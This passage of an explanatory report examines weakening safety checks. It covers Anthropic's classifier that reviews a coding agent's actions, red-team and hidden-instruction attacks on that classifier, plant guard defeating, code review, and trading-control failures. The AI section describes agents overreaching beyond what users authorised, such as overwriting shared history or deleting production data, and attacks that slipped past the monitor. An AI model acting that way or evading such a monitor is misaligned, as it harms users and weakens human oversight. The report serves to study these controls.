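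In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

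Anthropic considers auto mode's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every command. By that standard, auto mode helps most in the 25% of sessions that used to start in bypass mode. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. A far larger share of these prompts should involve real dangers than before. If 1 action in 1,000 overreaches, Anthropic's error rates imply that about one in six blocked actions is a real overreach. The experiments on rare targets suggest that people would miss fewer dangers when dangers are more common.

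Later tests gave broadly similar error rates. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. Across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of real requests. Artificial examples may be easier or harder than real ones, so these figures don't show which company's reviewer is better.

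Anthropic reports that in another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newer models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test gives little evidence of what the classifier added.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Error rates don't measure how much damage occurs in ordinary use. To study that damage, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual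 approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm at least that severe that the user had not explicitly requested.

Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised test. Early users of auto mode may have been more skilled or given the agent safer work. Anthropic also advised people to keep manual review for high-stakes systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have added the most dangerous work to the manual group, which could make manual approval look worse than it is.

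The way Anthropic selected the sessions could also produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and serious harm occurred in 10 sessions per mode. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Different flagging rates are plausible because the agent works longer without stopping in auto mode, so it has more chances to do something that looks suspicious.

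It is also unclear how often a person approved the harmful action. About half of command-line users had broad allow rules, so some of these actions may have run in manual mode without a prompt. If so, the gap would partly reflect actions that nobody was asked to approve, rather than careless approval. The comparison is still useful evidence that manual mode, as people used it, did not prevent serious harm. To measure how much auto mode reduces harm, Anthropic would need to assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

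### Where people still say no

Users refused 3% of individual actions but rejected 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent studies a project and proposes changes, which the user can approve or send back before the agent makes any. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work an agent does after each message from the user), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

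Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and watch for problems instead. Its later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found a similar division of labour. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, such as which commands to run. If this interpretation is right, people moved their checks to where their judgement is more useful. It is also possible that they gave up checking, and that plans and interruptions serve other purposes.

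The increase in interruptions is weak evidence that the check moved from approving actions to interrupting the agent. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt, so some of the increase comes from turning prompts off. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the five most common reasons specifically concerned danger.

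Users also rarely interrupt agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene. When they do, it can be too late, because an agent can delete a database before anyone notices. Anthropic later acknowledged that this supervision is fallible too, because users must be technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and that it is much less likely to work when several agents run together.

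Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These changes are consistent with employees adjusting their trust to the agent's reliability. But the success rate doesn't measure whether the agent did anything unsafe during a task, and a model classified which tasks had succeeded.

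The rejected plans are stronger evidence. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single actions, so they clearly don't approve everything the agent shows them. But a plan is a draft, and people often reject drafts because they prefer a different design or have thought of something to add. The rejection rate therefore shows that users read plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

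A safe plan can lead to a dangerous command. A developer may approve a plan to remove unused customer records without knowing that the agent will later run a command that deletes the wrong table. One of the standard ways to approve a plan in Claude Code also switches the session to auto mode, so the developer won't see that command unless the classifier blocks it. The classifier's most common mistake is to treat approval of a general goal as consent to a specific action. If people approve only plans, the classifier will have to interpret more of these vague approvals and will have more chances to make that mistake.

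The two readings therefore fit different parts of the old manual approval step. People still check whether the agent is doing the work they want, mostly by reading its plans. They have largely stopped checking whether each command is safe, and software now does most of that. Anthropic has published only one figure for plan rejections, so it is not known whether people will keep reading plans so closely.

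## Surveys of defeated machine guards and of approval boards

Few factories record when machine operators disable an interlock, so researchers have had to ask people how common this is and why operators do it. Other researchers have asked software developers about approval boards and code review.

### Where the 37% estimate comes from

Writers on machine safety often cite a German estimate that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines have been defeated, or made ineffective. The estimate comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a report for Germany's statutory accident insurers, which inspect their member firms. It is an average of people's opinions rather than a count of devices.

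Apfeld and colleagues wanted to inspect every firm, but the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000, so in 2004 they collected short questionnaires from 940 people instead. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were company staff and managers on training courses. Respondents were asked what percentage of protective devices on machines they thought were permanently defeated, and what percentage temporarily. Their average estimates were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%.

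The answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.5 and 20 percentage points, about as large as the averages. The questions did not specify a firm, industry or period, so a guard disabled for ten minutes a month could count the same as one disabled every afternoon. Inspectors' answers add up to 38% and safety specialists' to 32%. Specialists know their own firms better, but they may be reluctant to think badly of them.

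Later accounts dropped these qualifications. DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, said in a press release that tampering affected at least 37% of *machines*, although the question was about devices. ISSA, an international association of social security bodies, says the study showed that 37% of devices "had been tampered with". The percentage of machines affected can be much higher than the percentage of devices. If ten machines have four devices each and workers defeat one device on each of four machines, they have tampered with 40% of the machines but only 10% of the devices.

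### How workers defeat a guard, and who tolerates it

The project's second half has firmer evidence because it concerns real machines. Inspectors filled in a long form when they found a defeated device on a routine visit or someone at the firm pointed one out. They collected 202 cases, mostly from firms with fewer than 250 employees. Of the machines whose age was known, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem.

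Of the 126 descriptions of how someone had defeated a device, 92 involved a position switch, which detects whether a guard is closed. In one common design, closing the guard pushes a metal key into the switch, which then allows the machine to run. Workers detached the key and left it in the switch so the machine could run with the guard open. About three quarters of the cases required no specially made or purchased tool, and defeating a device took 12 minutes on average. According to Apfeld and colleagues, workers could quickly undo about 90% of the changes, which makes them easy to hide from an inspector.

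Managers often knew about defeated guards. Firms tolerated the practice in about 60% of the cases, and in 14% they expected operators to do it. (The 61% given at one point in the report is the share of cases in which nobody expected it.) In 19 cases the manufacturer's installation or service staff had shown how to defeat the guard, and ten machines came with the means to do so, such as a key or a code. In 15% of cases the guard was already defeated when the operator first used the machine. Some of these guards may never have worked as intended in that factory, so a high rate of defeated guards doesn't by itself show that safeguards weakened over time.

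The news report *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a British court case against a firm that had let workers dismantle safety devices for at least two years. An employee was injured, and the inspector said that a regular visual check would have revealed the disabled switch immediately.

### The reasons people give

The 940 respondents to the short questionnaire offered 1,605 explanations for why people defeat guards. About 43% of these were about working faster, coping with pressure or producing more, and another 15% were about convenience. Bonuses can explain only some of this, because the operator's pay depended on output in 28% of the 202 detailed cases.

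In those detailed cases, the benefits people named most often were faster work and a better view of what the machine was doing. They also named quicker fault clearing and setup. The researchers asked how much longer clearing a fault would take with the guard working. The 68 answers averaged 59% longer, although a few very high ones, up to 600%, raised that average.

Many machines gave workers no safe way to do part of their job. Someone setting up a lathe for a new part may need to watch closely as the tool approaches the metal. If the machine won't move at all while the door is open, the operator can either work without a proper view or defeat the switch. Workers had defeated guards on 100 machines for normal automatic running, and 60 of these had no safe provision for the manual work it required. For other tasks, such as setting up, 63 out of 82 had no such provision. Elsewhere the report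 gives the share without a safe solution as 30–40%, so the exact share is uncertain. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that works on safety standards, attributes much of the problem to the same cause.

### Later surveys

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a new survey that the insurers' research institute ran between 2020 and 2022. The survey covered all industries and counted machines instead of devices.

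| | 2004 survey | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940, mostly inspectors and safety specialists | 839, mostly safety specialists |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| Percentage of | protective devices | machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% | 17% |
| Total | 37% | 27% |

Both the industries surveyed and the thing counted changed, so the fall from 37% to 27% is not evidence of improvement. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier sample, respondents estimated that 39.6% of machines had defeated guards. The example of the ten machines explains why this doesn't show that the problem stayed the same either. When DGUV asked about the trend directly, 57% of respondents thought fewer machines were affected than ten years earlier and 19% thought more were. People chose whether to take part after seeing the survey at trade fairs,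 in journals or on social media, so those with a particular interest in the subject are probably over-represented.

Much as before, respondents said people most often defeated guards while finding and clearing faults (63%), setting up (52%) and repairing machines (51%). About half knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of it. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated guards, compared with 23% elsewhere, and the accident rate was about twice as high. Tolerance may well encourage the practice, but the same person answered all the questions, and someone who has investigated an accident is more likely to have found out what the managers knew.

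EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a French news item about the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated guards. The survey alone cannot have produced that number, because it recorded only whether an accident or near accident had ever happened.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. ISSA says that enquiries by German and Swiss insurers from 2011 found tampering to be very widespread, but it gives no separate Swiss figure. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, commissioned a study of computer-controlled machine tools, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*. The study linked defeating interlocks to setting up machines and testing new programs, among other tasks. A trade article about the study, *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), names poor machine design as an influence. The sample was small, so the study is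 better evidence of why British operators defeat interlocks than of how many do.

### Scoring the temptation to defeat a guard

If people defeat guards because of what they gain, a designer should be able to estimate the temptation before anyone uses the machine. The 2004 inspectors' form included a simple version of such an estimate, in which respondents rated how much each defeated device hindered the work in ten ways, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Restricting the view scored highest, at 2.6 on average. Limiting what the machine could be used for scored 2.06, slowing the work 2.01 and interrupting the process 1.98. Extra physical effort scored only 1.09, so making a guard lighter to open would have removed little of the temptation.

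Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, proposed a checklist for designers and buyers to judge how likely a protective device is to be bypassed. The insurers' research institute has since published an "assessment matrix" for rating the incentive to bypass a device, and DGUV recommends it to manufacturers and users of machines. For each of the machine's tasks, the assessor checks whether a worker can do it with the guard working, then rates what the worker would gain by defeating the guard, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions.

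This approach finds problems that a test of the guard alone would miss, such as a strong, reliable guard that makes it impossible to clear a jam. But the 2004 ratings cover only guards that workers had already defeated. Guards that nobody defeats might also score 2.6 for restricting the view, in which case the score wouldn't predict which guards get defeated. A proper test would be to rate guards on new machines and check a year later which ones workers had defeated.

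### Approval boards in DORA's surveys

Software developers have similar complaints about change advisory boards. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) tested whether approval by such a board or a senior manager is associated with better or worse software delivery. Almost 1,000 people answered, about half of them in North America and 38% in technology companies. They reported how often their organisation released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly the organisation recovered from failures, and what share of changes caused failures that needed fixing. DORA sorted them by these answers into four groups, from "elite" to "low" performers.

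People whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Only 12% of all respondents were low performers. DORA doesn't give the share of respondents who needed outside approval, but if it was half, about 17% of them would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the others. Most respondents who needed outside approval would still not have been low performers.

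DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It describes this as consistent with its earlier research; the 2018 book *Accelerate* summarises its surveys from 2014 to 2017. Boards might miss faults because, as DORA's guidance points out, people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. The data also supported the explanation that more approvals slow releases down, which leads teams to bundle more changes into each release, and these larger releases fail more often.

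DORA's summary says that approval boards harm stability, which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence that they help. A survey taken at one moment can't establish that boards cause the harm. Frequent failures may instead lead an organisation to set up a board, and DORA itself says that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. Old, tangled software could also cause both the failures and the demand for a board.

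Waiting for a board takes time, which explains part of the link with slow delivery. The finding about failures is harder to interpret, because the published results give failure rates in broad bands, the lowest of which is 0–15%. A board that cut failures from 12% to 4% would leave its organisation in that same band. The major changes in the FCA's records, which failed 3.8% of the time, would also fall into it. DORA's survey is therefore reasonable evidence that boards don't produce large improvements, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

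The respondents' jobs may also have biased their answers. Over half of the respondents worked in development, engineering or operations, where people are more likely to wait for a board's decision than to sit on the board. Someone frustrated by the wait might describe both the approval process and the organisation's performance more harshly than the records would justify.

### Reviewers of AI-assisted changes

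Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied code reviewers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Each survey respondent saw only some of the questions, and those who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared their experience then and now.

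| Reviewers' experience | At least half the time | More than before AI | Less than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A change was merged without the review they wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% |

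The last difference is too small to be conclusive, so it is not clear that these reviewers had lost the chance to review, but they were more likely to say they had reviewed a change badly. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Descriptions lacking context had become less common according to 47% of reviewers and more common according to 20%. Most people also thought that AI tools had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. Newman and colleagues conclude that using AI for review is not enough on its own.

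Reviewers say in these answers that changes arrive faster and in larger pieces than anyone can read properly. Machine operators and people waiting for an approval board complain instead that the check gets in the way of their work. Reviewers have that problem too, because reviewing takes time from their own projects, and 28% said it affected their other responsibilities at least half the time.

### Are these reasons excuses?

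In both fields, people say that the check doesn't fit the task as they have to do it. They would have a motive to say so even if it were false, because blaming a badly designed guard is more comfortable than admitting carelessness.

The German data allow some tests of this. Inspectors and safety specialists, who have no need to excuse themselves, also gave saving time as the main reason. Detailed forms filled in with help from the firm's staff were more likely to list setting up, adjusting, clearing workflow faults and cleaning as tasks that had led someone to defeat the guard. Staff may know the work better than a visiting inspector, but these are also the reasons that make tampering look necessary.

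A common reason people gave for defeating the guards on machining centres (automatic machines that cut and drill metal) was that the guards blocked the view. This reason looks doubtful, as Apfeld and colleagues point out that coolant and flying metal chips hide the work even when the door is open.

Guards also often stay disabled when the work no longer requires it. In 69% of cases where workers had defeated a device for a particular task, they did not restore it for automatic running, although doing so was usually quick. Workers had also defeated guards on 40 machines that provided a safe way to do the manual work. Obstruction therefore explains well why someone first defeats a guard, but habit, convenience and a low sense of danger probably explain why it stays defeated. On a six-point scale, operators rated the danger at 2.5 on average and inspectors at 4.2. This comparison is weaker than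 it looks, because operators completed that part of the form themselves in only 70 of the 202 cases. In another 96, an inspector completed it, sometimes with the operator's help.

Under-reporting would make the true rate higher than the surveys suggest. An inspector can easily miss a change that a worker reverses before the visit, and changes to a machine's software are even harder to see. Makers of position switches told the researchers privately that they sell far more of the separate keys than of the switches that go with them, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone admitting to tampering. Some of the extra keys must replace broken or lost ones, but the sales fit the idea that many are left permanently in a switch. The opinion surveys could also overstate the rate, since people whose job is to find unsafe machines may remember those best.

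Reviewers who say they rushed are admitting a failing, which makes their answers more credible than complaints about someone else's committee. In He and colleagues' logs from another company, the workload per reviewer doubled while the number of detailed reviews stayed flat. But Newman and colleagues invited only people who had recently posted a review comment, so their survey missed anyone who approves every change without comment and probably understates rubber-stamping. Only 9% of those invited gave usable answers, perhaps because the busiest reviewers had no time to reply.

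## Official findings on trading controls and kill switches

A financial regulator can examine a firm's internal documents after an accident, whereas surveys depend on what people choose to report. American and British regulators have done so at Knight Capital, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, and their findings describe in detail which controls failed. The Citigroup findings go back four years.

### The controls on an automated order

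In automated trading, a trader or customer enters an order, and an algorithm typically splits it into smaller orders to send to exchanges. Software checks each order's price and size against preset limits before it leaves the firm. An order over a limit triggers either a soft block, which the trader can override, or a hard block. Other controls cap the firm's total exposure or block orders sent too fast. Once trading starts, staff watch for alerts and decide whether to release orders that a control has suspended. If all these safeguards fail, someone can use the kill switch.

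The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Six months earlier, a computer-driven "flash crash" had briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to stop duplicate orders, orders outside set price or size limits, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a credit or capital limit. Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

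The European Union's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards that Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* identifies as Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. British regulators still hold firms to it. According to the FCA's summary, firms need limits on price, value and volume; live monitoring; and a "kill functionality" that immediately cancels all unexecuted orders. They also need approval from someone designated by senior management to introduce or substantially change a trading system. Both the American and European rules let firms choose their own limits, so a firm can have every required control and still set the limits too loosely for them to work.

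### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, which the SEC had approved only on 3 July. To take part, Knight had to change its order router, the software that splits orders and sends them out.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. No second technician checked the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the router's group had none.

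The missed server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders with that setting reached that server, they started the old function, which could no longer detect that an order was complete and so did not stop.

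Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. The SEC did not find that anyone had once read them carefully and then stopped, as habituation would imply.

After the market opened, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

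Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up at the open in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise automatic alerts, so staff watching it had to remember the limit. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about 3,300 times the account's limit.

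Knight had also given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's compliance review had recently concluded that its controls satisfied the new rule, but the reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule required a statement that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error.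 All nine people may have signed without reading closely, although a careful reader who was not a lawyer could also have missed the distinction.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

### Goldman Sachs, August 2013

In 2013, a Goldman Sachs employee switched off a control that was working. The firm was introducing software to match its own options orders with those of its customers. Its own orders were conditional and should have stayed inside the firm until a customer's order matched them. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1, and Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour on 20 August.

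As at Knight, nobody adequately reviewed the software change before it went live. National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015) quotes the SEC's finding that the employee who configured the software did not "fully understand" how it handled options orders.

Goldman had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing options orders when the orders exceeded a certain rate. The breakers tripped, and an employee in a monitoring unit called Mission Control lifted them. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a legal blog's summary of the case, says staff lifted them repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. The Star reported that the employee believed he had the authority to lift them and that no one objected. But the options traders had not authorised it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015),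 and nobody had told Mission Control that Goldman had switched to a new system the day before.

The breakers blocked the trading software, but Mission Control could lift them. The person deciding whether to do so had to judge whether each burst of orders was a fault or just heavy trading, without knowing about the change that made a fault likely. Habituation could have contributed if the breakers had often tripped for harmless reasons, but the SEC gave a simpler explanation: Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on lifting the breakers, and the staff responsible for them did not fully understand it.

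Goldman's price limits were also much wider before the market opened than during normal hours. The SEC found that limits like the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders.

Before the market opened, Goldman stopped creating new orders and began cancelling those it had sent, but about 1.5 million options contracts still traded within minutes of the open. The firm could have lost $500 million but lost only $38 million, because the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under their rules on obvious errors. The small loss is therefore a poor measure of how well Goldman's own controls worked.

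### Citigroup, May 2022

The Citigroup trader who created a $444 billion basket of shares did check its size. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, each worth about $7,684, instead of the field for their value. Another field normally showed the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. A data feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and continued without looking at other fields that showed the correct total.

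The pop-up with 711 warnings came next and showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the rest would have taken another 39 screens. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once without scrolling down. The basket had also triggered the $100 million soft block on total value. That warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed no figure, only a message that the value "cannot be found".

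Both regulators criticised the design of this pop-up, but its design can't fully explain the error. After overriding the warnings, the trader saw a second, much shorter box headed "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion. That was nearly 3,400 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK". Someone who has just checked a figure and found it correct may see no reason to read it again.

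The FCA traced what happened to the 349 orders in the basket.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the basket's value, while the people who were meant to approve or monitor the orders stopped none of it for nearly 14 minutes. The hard blocks missed so much because they applied to each share separately, with a limit of $2 billion per order, and the London desk had no hard block on the whole basket. The algorithm also happened to limit the sales by spreading them over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled.

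Two teams should have noticed sooner. The staff who normally monitored these orders were on leave, and one post on their desk had been vacant for a year despite efforts to fill it. The desk covering for them usually watched customers' orders. Within six seconds it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and it escalated none of them. When a leading index of European shares fell by about 4%, the covering desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why, not realising that Citigroup was selling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

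The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded a different trade correctly, and cancelled the orders at 9:10 after several attempts. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million.

### Four years of warnings at Citigroup

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) examined Citigroup's trading controls from April 2018 to May 2022. Its findings are especially useful because many come from audits written before an accident occurred, and so without hindsight.

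In August 2020, internal auditors reported that no one was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. They were auditing other desks, but the systems they named included the order system that the trader used in 2022. They warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market. The compliance department found a similar problem with overrides that October. Without monitoring, managers could not tell what share of the warnings traders were overriding, or whether that share was rising.

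An earlier incident suggests that traders had become used to the warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the desk where the 2022 accident later occurred dismissed a pop-up about price limits, which turned out to be a sign of a faulty software update. The trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, and this is only one person's explanation, but it is the most direct evidence of habituation in the three cases.

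Other Citigroup traders skipped a required approval. From January 2020 to February 2021, they made about 985 changes to the maximum order size in a system that quotes prices to customers. Each change needed approval from a risk and compliance council, but the traders didn't know this. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so most were probably harmless. The council would have had to consider about 70 requests a month, or about two if the rule had covered only increases. A narrower rule would have been easier to follow and would still have covered the riskiest changes.

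Citigroup also lost a control by accident. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in its order router because another system had already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off a check for duplicate orders, along with checks on volume and price. No one noticed until May, when the router sent more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the problem first, because Citigroup's monitoring relied on alerts from the check that was no longer running.

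In March 2020, staff had deliberately loosened another control, which suspended trading in a share if its price had moved by more than 5% since the order arrived. They raised the threshold to 15% because the COVID-19 pandemic had made prices more volatile. Raising it may well have been reasonable at the time, but leaving it there after markets calmed down was a mistake, and no one reviewed it until after the accident in 2022.

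The PRA told Citigroup in 2019, 2020 and 2021 that its controls were inadequate. Internal audits of the desk involved in the accident rated 79% of the tested controls effective in June 2018 and 61% in November 2020. The drop doesn't show that the controls got worse, because the auditors tested 19 controls in 2018 and 31 in 2020.

Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had found, and it kept the regulator informed, but in the PRA's view it did not fix certain weaknesses completely or quickly enough. The PRA had written to firms in 2020 about the importance of blocks on large trades. In its account, the PRA mentions no specific warning about the missing block on a basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013.

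### Which controls had weakened

Some of these controls had eroded, but others had never been adequate.

| Control | Evidence that it was once stronger |
|---|---|
| Knight: second check of new router code | None |
| Knight: capital limits that could stop orders | None |
| Knight: retired function's ability to stop | Worked until Knight moved the code in 2005 |
| Goldman: price limits before the market opened | None |
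| Goldman: circuit breakers | Worked until staff lifted them |
| Citigroup: hard block on a basket's total value in London | None |
| Citigroup: threshold for price moves | 5% until March 2020 |
| Citigroup: check for duplicate orders | Worked until January 2021 |
| Citigroup: approval of changes to order limits | None |

The missing controls mattered most at Knight and Citigroup. The SEC found that a simple second check of the new code could have prevented Knight's accident. At Citigroup, the New York desk's $4 billion limit on a basket would have stopped every order, because the mistaken basket was more than a hundred times that size. Keeping the price threshold at 5% would only have reduced the amount sold. At Goldman, by contrast, the circuit breakers had stopped the orders until an employee intervened.

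These cases offer only limited evidence that pressure to work faster weakens approval steps. The clearest example is Citigroup, where staff loosened a price threshold when volatile markets would have made it interrupt trading more often. Knight had less than a month between the approval of the exchange's programme and its launch, but the SEC did not blame the deadline.

As a business grows, its controls can cover less of its activity even if nobody weakens them. In 2021 Citigroup found that its system for documenting automated trading had not kept pace with the growing number of trading applications and changes.

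### Deciding to use a kill switch

A system with a kill switch keeps running until someone stops it, so any harm continues while that person hesitates. Hesitation at an approval gate causes a delay instead, because the work waits for a reviewer to approve it.

The decision is hard because stopping a healthy system also costs money, and staff may not know whether the system is faulty. Suppose that a needless stop costs $2 million in lost business and that a faulty system loses $10 million a minute, roughly Knight's average. Staff want five more minutes to investigate, which would cost $50 million if the system really is faulty. If *q* is the probability of a fault, stopping immediately is cheaper on average when

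*q* × $50 million > (1 − *q*) × $2 million

This is true when *q* is more than about 4%. Staff who wait until they are fairly sure of a fault will therefore usually wait much too long.

People still have reasons to wait. During an incident they don't know how much the firm is losing per minute, and Knight's monitoring screen was slow and hard to interpret. Serious faults are rare, so a surge in orders usually has an innocent explanation. Citigroup's covering desk saw the market falling but did not at first connect the fall with one of the firm's own orders. Anyone who stops a healthy system will also have to explain the lost business, whereas several people may share the blame for a slow response to a real fault.

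Staff may also need someone else's permission to stop a system. When Citigroup's router was sending 600 orders a second in May 2021, a technology support team sought approval from a trading desk before cancelling the order that was generating them. The exchange noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup had stopped the orders by 2:45. At that rate, the router would have sent about 650,000 orders in those 18 minutes. The PRA does not say how much of the delay came from seeking approval.

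Even a quick stop doesn't undo what has already happened. Knight still had to get rid of billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and Goldman's orders were already at the exchanges when it began cancelling them.

A firm can avoid some of this hesitation by setting a limit in advance and having software stop the system when the limit is reached, much as exchanges halt all trading after a sharp fall. Knight's software automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control.

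After an automatic stop, someone still has to decide when to restart. That decision is an ordinary manual approval, and Goldman's circuit breakers failed at that step. Citigroup's auditors raised a related concern in 2018, warning that unresolved problems could leave the firm unable to monitor properly when staff used a kill switch and when trading resumed.

### What published cases leave out

Regulators publish few cases, and mostly ones in which something went badly wrong. The Citigroup fine was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the regulator on the case. When a soft block makes a trader notice a typing error and cancel the order, the public never hears about it. The published cases therefore can't show what share of bad orders the controls catch, or how many firms have the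 same weaknesses but have not had an accident.

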